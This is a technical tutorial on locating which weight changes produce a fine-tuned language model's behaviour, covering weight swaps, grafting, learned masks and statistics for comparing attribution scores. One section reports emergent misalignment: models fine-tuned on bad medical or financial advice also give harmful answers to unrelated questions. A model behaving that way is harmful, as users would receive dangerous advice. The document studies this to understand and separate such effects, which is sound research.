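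A low score can therefore mean that a unit doesn't matter, or that it helps but fits the recipient poorly enough to cancel the benefit. A high score can also mislead, because a swap that makes the recipient worse at everything may shrink the difference between two token scores. If the donor has a smaller difference, this looks like movement toward the donor.

One easy check is to measure the loss on ordinary text before and after each swap, which shows whether the recipient still works as a language model. Another is to swap equally large units elsewhere, which shows how much damage any replacement does. In the earlier image-restoration results, random filters sometimes did nearly as much harm as selected ones, which suggests that this damage can be considerable. A more specific control would take the same unit from a third model, fine-tuned from the same base on something unrelated. For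 the panda problem, if a neuron from a translation model moved model B's answer as far as the maths model's neuron did, the effect would have nothing to do with maths. The studies here do not include this control, but the many published descendants of models such as Llama-3.1-8B make it easy to try.

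## Learning which weight changes produce a behaviour

Swapping one unit at a time can miss weight changes that act as partners or substitutes. Let $m_1$ and $m_2$ be the fractions we keep of two such changes, from 0 (base model) to 1 (model A). The target quantity might be $f = m_1 m_2$ for partners and $f = \min(m_1 + m_2,\, 1)$ for substitutes. In both cases, $f$ is 0 in the base model and 1 in model A.

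| | Partners | Substitutes |
|---|---|---|
| Effect of adding one change to the base model | 0 | 1 |
| Effect of removing one change from model A | 1 | 0 |
| Fewest changes that preserve the output | 2 | 1 |
| Fewest changes to remove to eliminate the output | 1 | 2 |

Since real models have too many combinations to test, a trained mask replaces the search with gradient descent. It uses the earlier blend of two sets of weights, with $m$ as the mask:

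$$\theta(m) = \theta_0 + m \odot (\theta_A - \theta_0)$$

The two models' weights stay fixed and training adjusts only $m$, either to preserve a behaviour while keeping few changes or to remove it while reverting few. Each unit's gradient depends on how much of every other change is present. The starting point matters because, for the two partners, both gradients are zero at $m = (0, 0)$, so training that starts there never changes $m$. At $(0.5, 0.5)$, both gradients are 0.5, so training increases both values.

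### Grafting

In *Task-Specific Skill Localization in Fine-tuned Language Models* (2023), Panigrahi, Saunshi and colleagues looked for the smallest set of parameters that carries a fine-tuned skill. They copied those parameters' fine-tuned values into the pretrained model, a step they called *grafting*. Most of their experiments use RoBERTa-base, an early language model with about 100 million parameters, fine-tuned separately on 13 classification tasks.

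The mask has one entry per parameter and initially selects the 0.001% of parameters that fine-tuning moved furthest. A set of learned numbers, all close to zero at first, controls which entries to flip. Each flip adds a parameter to the selection or drops one. Training these numbers on the task loss for only 100 steps kept the number of flips small. The grafted weights were not retrained.

Grafts of at most 0.01% of the parameters, fewer than 8,500, scored nearly as well as the full fine-tuned models. With the larger training sets, grafts averaged 91.3% on single-sentence tasks, compared with 92.0% for full fine-tuning. On two-sentence tasks, the averages were 80.9% and 84.3%. Panigrahi and colleagues describe this as recovering over 95% of performance, but they measure it as a share of the fine-tuned model's accuracy, not of the improvement from fine-tuning. On QNLI, where the model decides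 whether a sentence answers a question, the graft scored 84.7% and the fine-tuned model 88.0%. If the pretrained model scores 50% by guessing, the graft recovers about 91% of the improvement.

The size of a parameter's change was again a poor guide to its importance. At low sparsity levels, grafting the parameters that had moved most did much worse than grafting the learned set. Setting all the other parameters to zero, instead of to their pretrained values, also failed, even when the mask kept 90% of the network. The few thousand grafted parameters therefore produce the skill only by adjusting a pretrained network, which does most of the computation.

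Whether a small graft worked also depended on how the model was trained. Models fine-tuned on one task with AdamW, a common optimiser, had no sparse graft that performed well, whereas models trained with plain stochastic gradient descent did. Adding a small penalty on the total movement of the weights made sparse grafts work with AdamW too. So a failure to find a small mask may reflect the optimiser more than the skill, and two fine-tuned versions of one model could have masks of very different sizes only because they were trained with different optimisers.

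Panigrahi and colleagues fine-tuned one RoBERTa model on eight datasets at once and trained a separate mask for each. The regions overlapped very little, though slightly more between similar tasks, such as two kinds of sentiment classification. Grafting one region helped its own task and a few related ones. Combining the regions of a group of tasks kept around 70% of the accuracy gains for that group, and ten more training steps raised this to about 80%.

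These masks all come from a single fine-tuned model, so a parameter selected by two masks has the same value in both. In two fine-tuned versions of one model, that parameter would usually have different values. Models A and B could both depend on changes to the same row but in opposite directions, and the overlap between their masks would not show the difference.

*Dynamic Weight Grafting* (2025) extended the method by grafting different components at different token positions to find where in a sentence a fine-tuned model retrieves a newly learned fact.

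### One ranking for every size of mask

A mask trained for one size doesn't say which of its units matter most, and every other size requires another training run. Matryoshka Attribution, the method that Arora and colleagues introduced, learns one ranking for all sizes. It gives every unit a score, starting at zero, and repeats four steps:

1. Draw a random budget $k$ between 1 and $N - 1$, where $N$ is the number of units.
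2. Convert the scores into a mask whose entries sum to $k$.
3. Blend the two sets of weights with this mask and compute the loss.
4. Update the scores by gradient descent.

Step 2 uses the *sigmoid top-k* function. If $s_i$ is the score of unit $i$ and $\sigma$ is the sigmoid, an S-shaped curve from 0 to 1, then

$$m_i = \sigma(s_i + c_k), \qquad \text{with } c_k \text{ chosen so that } \sum_i m_i = k$$

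Three units with scores 2, 0 and −2 get mask values of 0.71, 0.25 and 0.04 for a budget of 1, and 0.96, 0.75 and 0.29 for a budget of 2. Every value rises with the budget and the order never changes, so each larger set contains the smaller ones. To test a ranking, Arora and colleagues switch to a hard mask, which keeps the top $k$ changes in full and removes the rest.

A ranking produces nested sets of weight changes, which may not be the best sets at every size when some changes only work together. For example, let $f = 0.3\,m_1 + m_2 m_3$, where $m_i$ is 1 if change $i$ is included and 0 otherwise. The best single change is the first, but the best pair is the second and third, so no ranking can give the best set of both sizes. Such conflicts may be rare in practice. When Arora and colleagues used two older methods to train separate masks of different sizes, on average 97% and 90% of the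 units in a smaller mask were also in the larger one. However, those masks covered activations, and weights could behave differently.

How budgets are drawn affects which part of the ranking is reliable. If all budgets are equally likely, only about one step in a hundred trains a mask that keeps less than 1% of the changes. In the activation experiments, drawing small budgets more often gave better small sets but somewhat worse large ones, so it is probably the better setting for anyone who wants a short list of weights.

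For weights, the units are vectors whose length equals the width of the residual stream, plus the normalisation vectors. An MLP neuron has three, one each from its gate, up and down projections. Arora and colleagues chose these vectors because they usually have a meaning of their own, unlike arbitrary directions in weight space. The attention and MLP layers of Llama-3.1-8B have about 1.7 million such units, few enough to train a score for each. The earlier warning about value matrices still applies, because a row of a value matrix depends on the head's internal coordinates.

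### Training on a reward

For the panda problem, the loss can be the score for "4" minus the score for "2", which has a gradient. But many behaviours, such as reasoning correctly or writing in French, only show in a whole answer. The model produces an answer by sampling one token after another, and gradients can't pass through the sampling.

Arora and colleagues use reinforcement learning for this. The blended network writes several completions for each prompt, and a reward function scores them. Each completion's *advantage* is the difference between its reward and the group's average, divided by the group's standard deviation. If two of four solutions to the panda problem reach the right answer and earn 1 while the others earn 0, the advantages are +1 and −1. Training then changes the mask so that completions with positive advantages become more likely. If all completions earn the same reward,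 the method skips the group because it provides no information.

In the refusal experiment mentioned earlier, 1% to 2% of the weight change carried most of the behaviour.

Comparing a single prediction requires a fixed input, which training on a reward doesn't provide because every new mask produces new text. The scores from reward training describe a general behaviour across many prompts. The difference between token scores is the better objective for explaining why models A and B prefer different next tokens.

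### The first training step is a path attribution

Arora and colleagues prove that their method begins as a form of integrated gradients, the basis of path attribution. All scores start at zero, so every unit gets the same mask value, $t = k/N$. The blended network is therefore a point on the straight line between the two models, and drawing a random budget picks a random point on that line.

Let $g_i(t)$ be the derivative of the loss with respect to unit $i$'s mask value at such a point. For a row, this is the sum over its weights of gradient times weight change. Let $\bar g(t)$ be the average over all units, and $\eta$ the learning rate. After one step of stochastic gradient descent, the expected score is

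$$\mathbb{E}[s_i] \approx -\frac{\eta}{6}\int_0^1 6t(1-t)\,\big(g_i(t) - \bar g(t)\big)\,dt$$

with an error that shrinks in proportion to $1/N$. The minus sign gives high scores to changes that lower the loss. The score differs from ordinary path attribution in two ways. It subtracts the average unit's contribution, and it gives most weight to the middle of the path and none to the ends. Drawing the budgets from a different distribution makes the weighting even. The proof is about activations, but it treats the loss simply as a function of the mask, so it should also cover weights.

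This first step does little to distinguish the partners from the substitutes above. If there are also many irrelevant units, the weighted integral is 0.5 for each of the two partners and each of the two substitutes. Only later steps, in which the mask is no longer uniform, can reveal how the changes combine.

The result also depends on the optimiser. In their weight experiments, Arora and colleagues used Adam, which rescales each update. With its usual settings, Adam's first step depends only on how often $g_i(t) - \bar g(t)$ is negative or positive along the path, not on its size.

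Unlike path scores, the learned scores don't add up to the change in the target quantity. Adding 10 to every score leaves every mask the same, so the scores only rank the weights. For this reason, and because the method optimises its objective directly, Arora and colleagues argue that the impossibility theorem doesn't apply to it. Since the scores are only a ranking, subtracting a score of 2 in model B from a score of 3 in its sibling, model A, gives a meaningless number.

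### Separating a narrow lesson from its side effects

A model fine-tuned on a narrow set of bad examples, such as misleading medical advice, may also give harmful answers to unrelated questions, an effect known as *emergent misalignment*. Arora and colleagues asked whether the same weight changes produce both the intended behaviour and this side effect.

They fine-tuned instruction-tuned models with LoRA on several datasets, training on 7,200 examples from each and holding out 800. Two datasets contained bad medical or financial advice. The others taught harmless habits that are easy to check automatically. One paired French prompts with German answers, which had the side effect of making the model answer English prompts in German. Others taught pirate speech, British spelling, or writing entirely in lower or upper case. They then trained the mask to minimise the original training loss. For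 comparison, they ranked the same units at random, by gradient times weight change at either end of the path, and by Expected Gradients.

The top 0.1% of the weight change recovered almost all of the improvement in loss on held-out examples, but less of the improvement on the training examples. Arora and colleagues interpret the rest of the training improvement as memorisation. Keeping under 1% of the weight change was enough to restore the intended behaviour, while restoring the side effect usually took more. On some datasets, keeping less than 0.1% preserved the intended behaviour and almost completely removed the side effect. The two were hard to separate in other cases, including medical advice in Qwen 2.5 14B and letter case in Gemma 2 9B.

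The most useful part of a weight change is therefore sometimes too small to cause the side effect, but this doesn't show that the side effect depends on its own set of units. Units that contribute only to the side effect would rank late, because the mask was trained only on the intended behaviour. However, the side effect might also need a larger total change, regardless of which units supply it. Training a second mask on the side effect and comparing the two rankings would help distinguish these explanations.

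### A test with known answers

Nobody knows which weights matter in a real language model, so Arora and colleagues also used a toy network in which the correct connections are known. It is based on a design that Olah and colleagues published in 2025.

The network has to learn how 128 inputs determine 128 outputs. The true connections form eight separate blocks, each with 16 inputs and 16 outputs, and only about a tenth of the possible connections within a block exist. The network passes all the inputs through a layer of 16 numbers. Multiplying the matrices before and after this layer gives 16,384 effective connections, which the network can't set independently because the layer is so narrow. As a result, it learns many spurious connections, called *interference weights*, along with the roughly 200 true ones.

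The task was to rank the effective connections so that the real ones come first. The baselines included the size of each connection, how often its input and output are active together, and two scores that combine size with activity. Expected Gradients and Matryoshka Attribution did far better than all the baselines. Their scores also agreed almost perfectly with the effect of removing one connection at a time.

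The methods differed on the harder tests. A gradient method, apparently Expected Gradients, was best at finding the real connections. Matryoshka Attribution, trained with Adam, was best at keeping the loss low when only the top-ranked connections remained. Some of its masks had a lower loss than the complete network because they left out harmful interference.

The set of weights that works best together therefore doesn't necessarily correspond to the true mechanism. The experiment provides only limited evidence about two fine-tuned versions of one model, because it removes connections from a single small network by setting them to zero and involves no fine-tuning.

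### Models A and B as the two endpoints

Two siblings could also serve as the endpoints, an extension that Arora and colleagues did not test:

$$\theta(m) = \theta_B + m \odot (\theta_A - \theta_B)$$

In the panda example, the gap between the scores for "2" and "4" was 5.0 in model A and 2.0 in model B. We could train $m$ to raise model B's gap using as few of model A's rows as possible, which would rank the rows by how much they help in combination. Starting from model A and lowering its gap may produce a different ranking, for the same reason that partners and substitutes gave different answers above.

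Written in terms of the base model, the direct mask is

$$\theta(m) = \theta_0 + m \odot (\theta_A - \theta_0) + (1 - m) \odot (\theta_B - \theta_0)$$

Each row loses model B's change in the same proportion as it gains model A's. If training on programming data also changed a row in a way that helps with arithmetic, model A's change to that row will seem less useful than it is. Training a separate mask for each weight change would remove this constraint but double the number of scores.

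The direct mask can't help when both models give the same answer. If model B already prefers "2" as strongly as model A does, $m = 0$ meets the objective, so there is nothing to learn. The alternative is to train one mask from the base model to A and another from the base model to B, using the same prompts, target quantity, budgets and number of steps, and then compare their rankings. This comparison is informative only if a mask for a single model is reasonably stable.

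### More than one mask can fit

When two weight changes can substitute for each other, the masks $(1, 0)$, $(0, 1)$ and $(0.5, 0.5)$ have the same size and produce the same output. A method that returns the first does not reveal the second. In *Crafting Reversible SFT Behaviors in Large Language Models*, Lin, He and colleagues (2026) similarly argue that a fine-tuned model may still carry a behaviour through pathways outside a sparse subnetwork found after training.

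Two siblings could therefore have identical mechanisms and still get different masks. Matryoshka Attribution partly protects against this because it starts all scores at zero, so two exact substitutes would receive the same gradient at every step and keep equal scores. The scores of near-substitutes will diverge, and small differences in the random budgets or prompts could determine which one scores higher.

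The available evidence on stability is indirect. Arora and colleagues repeated their activation experiments with three random seeds. The average benchmark score had a standard deviation of 0.04 around a mean of 2.03, but on one task the standard deviation was 0.43 around a mean of 2.50. Runs with similar scores may still involve different units, because all three substitute masks above would score the same.

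Anyone comparing two fine-tuned models should therefore train several masks for each model first. If two masks for model A differ as much as a mask for A differs from a mask for B, the difference between the A and B masks is little evidence that the models differ. It also helps to train another mask for the same model that excludes the units in the first. If the second mask works as well as the first, the model has at least two sets of weight changes that are each sufficient to produce the behaviour, and removing the behaviour will require reverting changes in both.

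### The objective decides what the mask contains

A mask keeps whichever weight changes improve its objective. If the reward for the panda problem is 1 whenever "2" appears in the answer, a solution that ends with "4 babies" but mentions "25%" also gets a reward of 1, so the mask may favour changes that make the model mention percentages. Even in the same model, a reward for the right final answer and a reward for counting couples correctly could select different rows. Comparing sibling models requires the same reward for both, and that reward should be equally accurate on each model's writing style. A checker that scores worked solutions accurately but often scores short programs incorrectly would by itself create a difference between the maths model and the programming model.

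Training the mask can also create a behaviour that neither model had. *Rethinking Fine-Tuning* (2025) uses masks to teach vision-language models new tasks. It keeps the pretrained weights unchanged and trains only a number for each weight that scales it down. A mask over a weight change is more restricted, because it can only set each weight between two given values, but 1.7 million scores still give it a lot of freedom.

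A grafted model can be a better classifier in some respects than the fine-tuned model it came from, but a less faithful account of that model. On two-sentence tasks, the grafted models of Panigrahi and colleagues gave the same answer as the fine-tuned ones only 88.9% of the time. Their confidence also matched their accuracy much more closely. On QNLI, the average gap between confidence and accuracy was 10.2 percentage points for the fine-tuned model and 1.0 for the graft.

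Lin and colleagues train a mask and the weight change together to concentrate a behaviour in a small part of the network, while all weights outside that part return to their base-model values. This reached 2.4 to 2.9 times the sparsity of training a mask alone. The behaviour's location is known only because training put it there, so it is little evidence of where ordinary fine-tuning would have put the same behaviour. The method therefore can't be used to compare two fine-tuned versions that already exist.

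To find out whether a mask locates a behaviour or creates it, one can train a second mask of the same size on a weight change that shouldn't contain the behaviour. For the panda problem, this could be the change in a translation model fine-tuned from the same base, or model A's own change with the rows shuffled within each matrix. If the second mask also makes the base model answer "2", mask training can produce the answer from unrelated changes, and the mask for model A is not evidence of what maths training did. Testing the mask on prompts not used to train it is also necessary but not sufficient, because an ability created by the mask can generalise too.

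## Comparing two sets of contribution scores

Gradients, weight swaps and masks each give one list of scores per model. To compare models A and B, we need two lists computed with the same prompts, target quantity, reference point and units, preferably units whose scores don't change under weight symmetries. We then need to know how similar the lists are, which units account for the differences, and whether two analyses of a single model would differ just as much. Most of the measures below suit gradient and swap scores, but learned mask scores can be compared only by rank.

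### Scale and sign

A difference in confidence between the models changes the scale of their gradient scores, which is one reason to use the gap between the scores for "2" and "4" as the target quantity instead of the log-probability. For the differences in scale that remain, one can divide each score by the total size of the list:

$$\tilde s_i = \frac{s_i}{\sum_j |s_j|}$$

Dividing path scores by their sum, which equals the change in the target quantity, can produce very large values when positive and negative scores nearly cancel. For example, if two units score 5 and −4.9, their sum is 0.1 and the normalised scores are 50 and −49. Normalising each prompt before averaging is also better, because otherwise the prompts with the largest gradients will dominate the average.

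Normalising removes the overall scale of the scores. If all of model A's scores are twice model B's, the two normalised lists are identical, even though every unit may matter twice as much in A. The totals therefore belong in the results too. *XU-RS* (2026), a paper on explaining uncertainty in language models, accounts for scale when it checks repeated calculations on one prompt. It requires a cosine similarity of at least 0.99, which scale doesn't affect, and a difference of at most 10% of the second vector's length, which scale does affect.

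Signs matter as well. Suppose two neurons score (3, 1) in model A and (−3, 1) in model B. The absolute scores are identical, but the first neuron favours "2" in one model and "4" in the other, so signed scores are better for comparing a single prediction. Absolute scores are useful for averages over many prompts, where a unit's positive and negative effects would cancel, but they make unrelated models look alike. For two long lists of independent, normally distributed scores with mean zero, the expected cosine similarity is about 0 with signed scores and about $2/\pi$, or 0.64, with absolute scores.

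### Measures that can disagree

*Cosine similarity* treats each list as a vector and measures the angle between the two:

$$\cos(s_A, s_B) = \frac{\sum_i s_{A,i}\,s_{B,i}}{\sqrt{\sum_i s_{A,i}^2}\,\sqrt{\sum_i s_{B,i}^2}}$$

The largest scores dominate it. Spearman's *rank correlation* replaces every score with its rank and correlates the ranks, so the millionth unit counts as much as the first. *Top-k overlap* compares only the $k$ highest-scoring units in each model. If $T_A$ and $T_B$ are those sets, the Jaccard overlap is the number of shared units divided by the number of units in either set:

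$$J = \frac{|T_A \cap T_B|}{|T_A \cup T_B|}$$

For example, suppose one neuron out of 10,000 scores 100 in both models, and all the other scores are independent noise with a standard deviation of 0.1. The cosine similarity is 0.99 and the rank correlation is about zero. The two top-100 lists share about two neurons, the large one and another by chance. Someone could describe these models as almost identical or almost unrelated, depending on the measure.

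Measures also disagree on real scores, though less sharply. *Surrogate Fidelity* (2026) ran the same attribution twice on GPT-4o and got an ordinary correlation of 0.953 but a rank correlation of 0.869, because the many scores near zero changed order. *CircuitSteer* (2026) identified connections in Gemma-2-2B that matter to toxicity and to sycophancy, and built a steering vector from each set. When it redrew the examples, the connections had a Jaccard overlap of 0.77 for toxicity and 0.58 for sycophancy, but the vectors had cosine similarities of 0.90 and 0.97. Toxicity is therefore more stable by Jaccard overlap, but sycophancy is more stable by cosine similarity. The vectors average over many features, so replacing some connections barely changes them.

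The choice of $k$ is arbitrary, so it makes sense to report several values. An alternative, which *Fine-grained Analysis of Brain-LLM Alignment through Input Attribution* (2025) uses for words, is to take the smallest set that covers a fixed percentage of the total attribution. The sizes of the two sets then also show which list is more concentrated. *Rank-biased overlap* avoids a single cut-off by averaging the overlap at every depth $d$, with less weight on greater depths:

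$$\text{RBO} = (1-p)\sum_{d\ge 1} p^{\,d-1}\,\frac{|T_A(d)\cap T_B(d)|}{d}$$

Here $T_A(d)$ is model A's top $d$ units, and $p$ sets the average depth the measure reaches in the lists, about $1/(1-p)$ places. *How Context Attribution Handles What the Model Already Knows* (2026) uses this measure to compare a base model's ranking of passages in a prompt with a fine-tuned model's. Setting $p$ to 0.9 suits short lists like these, but a list of 10,000 weights would need about 0.9999.

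All of these measures can also mix agreement about which layers matter with agreement about which units matter within them. If scores in layer 30 are ten times those in layer 5 in both models, the overall rank correlation will be positive even when the rankings within each layer are unrelated. Comparing each layer's share of the total separately from the scores within each layer avoids this. Layer 20 could have nearly the same share in models A and B, while the correlation between the two models' scores for its neurons is near zero.

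### Has the weight changed, or the model's sensitivity to it?

Similarity measures describe whole lists. For a single weight, the difference in gradient times weight between the siblings has an exact split. Write $g_A$ and $g_B$ for the weight's gradients in the two models:

$$\theta_A g_A - \theta_B g_B = \underbrace{\frac{(\theta_A-\theta_B)(g_A+g_B)}{2}}_{\text{weight term}} + \underbrace{\frac{(g_A-g_B)(\theta_A+\theta_B)}{2}}_{\text{sensitivity term}}$$

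To check this, multiply out both terms:

$$\tfrac12(\theta_A g_A + \theta_A g_B - \theta_B g_A - \theta_B g_B) + \tfrac12(\theta_A g_A - \theta_A g_B + \theta_B g_A - \theta_B g_B)$$

The mixed products $\theta_A g_B$ and $\theta_B g_A$ cancel, which leaves the original difference. The weight term is zero if the weight is the same in both models, and the sensitivity term is zero if the weight's gradient is the same in both.

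The three-weight network from the beginning, $f = w_2(w_1x_1 + w_3x_2)$ with $x_1 = 1$ and $x_2 = 0$, includes a weight that gains contribution without changing:

| Weight | Value in A, B | Gradient in A, B | Score in A, B | Difference | Weight term | Sensitivity term |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $w_1$ | 3, 0.1 | 2, 2 | 6, 0.2 | 5.8 | 5.8 | 0 |
| $w_2$ | 2, 2 | 3, 0.1 | 6, 0.2 | 5.8 | 0 | 5.8 |
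| $w_3$ | 0, 50 | 0, 0 | 0, 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The scores of $w_1$ and $w_2$ differ by the same amount between the two models, so subtraction can't distinguish them. The split shows that $w_2$ scores higher in model A only because its input is larger there. This agrees with the earlier swap, in which giving model A the sibling's $w_2$ had no effect.

The split can also reveal differences that cancel out when the scores are subtracted. In the two-weight network $f = w_1w_2$, with weights (2, 1) in model A and (1, 2) in model B, $w_1$ scores 2 in both models, so the difference is 0. The split gives a weight term of +1.5 and a sensitivity term of −1.5.

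The straight path between the two models also gave $w_1$ a score of magnitude 1.5. The weight term multiplies the difference in a weight by the average of its gradients in the two models, which is a two-point approximation of path attribution. The sum of this term over all weights therefore approximates $f(\theta_A) - f(\theta_B)$. In the three-weight network, the sum equals the true gap of 5.8, while the raw score differences sum to 11.6.

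The sensitivity term shows that a gradient differs but not why. Usually other weights cause the difference, but a weight can also change its own gradient. If $f = w^2$ and $w$ is 2 in model A and 1 in model B, the scores are 8 and 2, and the difference of 6 splits into two equal terms of 3, even though there are no other weights. The split also requires shared coordinates. Rescaling a neuron in one model doesn't change the score difference, but it moves part of that difference from one term to the other. The two-weight network is an example, because its two versions are rescalings of each other.

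### How much overlap chance produces

Suppose each model has 1,000,000 units and we select the top 10,000 in each. If the two selections were unrelated, each of model A's units would have a 1% chance of being in model B's list, so the expected number of shared units is

$$\frac{10{,}000 \times 10{,}000}{1{,}000{,}000} = 100$$

The two lists would together contain 19,900 different units, so their Jaccard overlap would be 100/19,900, or about 0.5%. The standard deviation of the shared count is about 10. Finding 150 shared units would therefore be very unlikely by chance, but the models would still share only 1.5% of their top units.

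*Circuit Condensation* (2026) reports both the overlap and its ratio to chance for circuits (sets of important connections) found with different random seeds. When the task was to name who receives an object, the Jaccard overlap was 0.53, or 205 times chance. On a task about code documentation, the overlap was higher (0.76) but the ratio was lower (45 times chance). The ratio depends heavily on the sizes of the circuits and the whole network, so it is a poor measure of similarity by itself.

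Random sets drawn from the whole network are also too easy to beat. Suppose the million units are spread evenly over 32 layers, and both models' top 10,000 lie in the same four layers, 2,500 in each. Unrelated selections within those layers would share 2,500 × 2,500 / 31,250 = 200 units per layer, or 800 in total. An observed overlap of 850 would be 8.5 times the simple chance figure but hardly more than the layer-matched one. In general, if $a_l$ and $b_l$ are the numbers of selected units in layer $l$ and $n_l$ is the layer's size, the expected overlap is

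$$\sum_l \frac{a_l\,b_l}{n_l}$$

The layer-matched control is stricter because it excludes agreement about which layers matter. That agreement may be real, but it doesn't support a claim about particular neurons or rows. Matching the type of matrix as well would make the control stricter still.

Even a comparison with a matched random set can't show whether the overlap comes from fine-tuning. Any two models fine-tuned from Llama-3.1-8B share units that the base model already relied on, so lists scored against zero should overlap heavily. The translation model suggested earlier as a control for weight swaps would help here too. If the lists for models A and B overlap no more with each other than each does with the translation model's list, the overlap probably comes from the base model.

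### Comparing each model with itself

Two analyses of the same model rarely agree perfectly, so differences between models that are no larger than this disagreement may be noise. In *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2025) searched for circuits in GPT-2 small, Llama-3.2-1B and its instruction-tuned version. They redrew the prompts 100 times with replacement and repeated the search each time. Averaged over models and tasks, two circuits from the same model had a Jaccard overlap of 0.561. An overlap of 0.56 between two fine-tuned versions could therefore come from resampling alone. Méloux and colleagues tentatively suggest 0.8 as the minimum for calling a circuit stable.

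In GPT-2 small, the exact effect of a connection between components had a standard deviation across prompts of about half its mean. For gradient estimates, the standard deviation was often larger than the mean. These figures are for connections rather than weights, but the sources of noise are likely to be similar. If the standard deviation equals the mean, averaging over 100 independent prompts gives a standard error of 10% of the mean. More inputs seem to help, since *Seeing Through Circuits* (2026) found that circuits in vision transformers became steadily more stable as the number of images grew. The inputs also need to pose the same kind of problem. *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs* (2026) analyses each sentence template separately because different templates activate different circuits.

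For siblings, the simplest control is to split the prompts randomly into two halves and score both models on each. The correlations might look like this (the figures are invented):

| Comparison | Correlation |
|---|---|
| Model A on one half, model A on the other | 0.60 |
| Model B on one half, model B on the other | 0.50 |
| Model A on one half, model B on the other | 0.45 |

Most of the apparent difference between the two models may be noise, because the correlation between their scores, 0.45, is only slightly lower than the 0.50 between model B's own two sets of scores. The last comparison uses different halves of the prompts because scoring both models on the same prompts would let the peculiarities of those prompts affect both lists and raise the correlation.

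Splitting the data also helps identify which units differ. Among a million units that don't differ, a test with a 1% false-positive rate flags about 10,000. Selecting units on one half of the data and measuring their differences again on the other half removes most of these false positives.

Splitting the prompts supports claims only about the two checkpoints being compared. A broader claim, that maths data and programming data lead to different weights being used, requires repeating the fine-tuning with new random seeds, which change the order of the data and the starting values of any adapters. Two maths runs will also differ from each other, and the difference between a maths run and a programming run should be larger. *Non-identifiability of Explanations from Model Behavior in Deep Networks* (2026) measured variation between runs in image models by training ten copies of each architecture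 and averaging the correlations between the predictions of all 45 pairs.

We can then use a relabelling test to check whether models from the same recipe are more alike than models from different recipes. We subtract the average similarity between recipes from the average similarity within them, then repeat the calculation for every possible reassignment of the recipe labels. The p-value is the fraction of assignments that give a difference at least as large as the original. Three runs per recipe allow only ten distinct groupings, so the smallest possible p-value is 0.1. Four runs allow 35, which lowers it to 0.03. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) used a test of this kind to compare circuits found with different groups of inputs. In Pythia-1.4b, the cosine similarity between attribution profiles was 0.994 within a group and 0.990 between groups (p = 0.0001), so the difference is almost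 certainly real but tiny.

Fine-tuning may also cause some changes regardless of what the data contains. Ciaperoni, Pappalardo and colleagues (2026), in *Comparing Explanations is Not Enough, Explain the Change*, fine-tuned a model on bad medical advice and made a placebo by fine-tuning the same base model on correct advice with identical settings. The two models differ only in the quality of the advice, which makes them an unusually well-controlled sibling pair. Training on bad advice significantly reduced how often the model recommended urgent care, while the placebo training had no significant effect.

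Ciaperoni and colleagues then scored the words of a prompt in the base model and in the model trained on bad advice. "Headache" scored highest in the fine-tuned model, but after subtracting the base model's scores, the most diagnostic change was an increase for "mild". "Mild" ranked first with all three fine-tuning seeds. The researchers still describe such differences as mainly correlational. The same caution applies to differences between weight scores, so a unit that passes these checks still has to be tested with a swap.

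### Correcting a correlation for noise

Noise in the scores lowers the correlation between them. If $r_{AA}$ and $r_{BB}$ are the reliabilities of the two lists, meaning how well each correlates with a repeat of itself, the classical correction is

$$r_{\text{true}} = \frac{r_{\text{observed}}}{\sqrt{r_{AA}\,r_{BB}}}$$

With the figures above, this gives $0.45/\sqrt{0.6 \times 0.5} = 0.82$. Without noise, the two lists would be quite similar.

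The correction assumes that each score is a true value plus random error, and that the errors are unrelated to the true values and to each other. The reliabilities also have to describe the same amount of data as the observed correlation. Here they do, because all three figures come from half the prompts. If 0.45 came from all the prompts instead, the reliabilities would need adjusting first. The Spearman–Brown formula estimates the reliability of the full set from the correlation $r$ between its halves:

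$$r_{\text{full}} = \frac{2r}{1+r}$$

This raises the reliabilities from 0.6 to 0.75 and from 0.5 to 0.67, which lowers the corrected correlation from 0.82 to 0.64. *Sanity Checks for Attention Surgery* (2026) combines half-sample reliabilities with a full-sample correlation, so it treats the corrected value only as a diagnostic. It classes effects as reliable if their reliability is at least 0.6 and as unresolvable if it is below 0.3. When an effect is unresolvable, a low correlation with another quantity is not evidence that the two are unrelated.

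Reliability estimates are uncertain, and dividing by a value near zero can give absurd results. *Measured or Real?* (2026) corrected the correlation between two measures of how hard training images are, using two training seeds. Within single classes of images, the corrected correlation was above 1 or below −1 in 70 of 100 cases. Using all 50,000 images together, the paper's recommended method raised the correlation from 0.64 to a plausible 0.88.

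The formula is safer for checking whether noise could explain a low correlation. *The Illusion of Robustness* (2026) studied which questions language models answer differently when irrelevant text comes before the question. On one benchmark, the reliabilities were high enough that a true correlation of 0.30 between two models would still appear as at least 0.22. The observed correlations were close to zero, so noise alone couldn't explain them.

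The correction can't fix systematic error. A gradient score will be repeatable but wrong if saturation makes it miss the same neurons every time.

### Planting a change in a known place

Researchers can test whether scores are correct, as well as repeatable, by making a model learn something in weights they have chosen and checking whether a method finds those weights. Chang, Thomason and Jia did this in *Do Localization Methods Actually Localize Memorized Data in LLMs?* (2023), using 156 sentences that define things that became well known in 2021, after the models' training data ended. For each sentence, they picked a random 0.1% or 1% of the MLP neurons and trained only those neurons' output vectors until the model had memorised the sentence.

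The table shows the percentage of the planted 0.1% that each method found when it selected 0.1% of the neurons in each layer.

| Method | GPT-2 (124M) | GPT-2 XL (1.5B) | Pythia (6.9B) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mask with nearly all-or-nothing values | 56.4 | 47.5 | 46.4 |
| Mask with a penalty on its total size | 58.9 | 35.4 | 48.5 |
| Removing one neuron at a time | 54.1 | 14.3 | not tested |
| Integrated gradients from zero activation | 53.5 | 13.8 | 29.3 |
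| Size of the neuron's output | 11.1 | 7.5 | 34.0 |
| Random | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 |

All the methods did far better than chance, but none found much more than half of the planted neurons. Chang and colleagues suggest that masks did best because they consider many neurons together. The methods probably also missed planted neurons because they all measure a neuron's contribution against zero, so pretrained neurons that help produce the sentence can displace planted ones from the list. Chang and colleagues acknowledge that some planted neurons may not contribute at all.

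None of these methods used the original model. Subtracting its weights from the modified model's would reveal the planted vectors, since nothing else changed. Any score multiplied by the weight change would also be zero for every other weight. A fair test of scores based on weight changes therefore has to change other weights too.

Dankers and Titov (2024), in *Generalisation First, Memorisation Second?*, used such a design for whole layers. They fine-tuned 12-layer models on two tasks at once. Training on one task could change every layer, while training on the other, in which 15% of the training examples had wrong labels, could change only two. A method succeeded if it ranked one of those two layers first, which a random guess would do 17% of the time.

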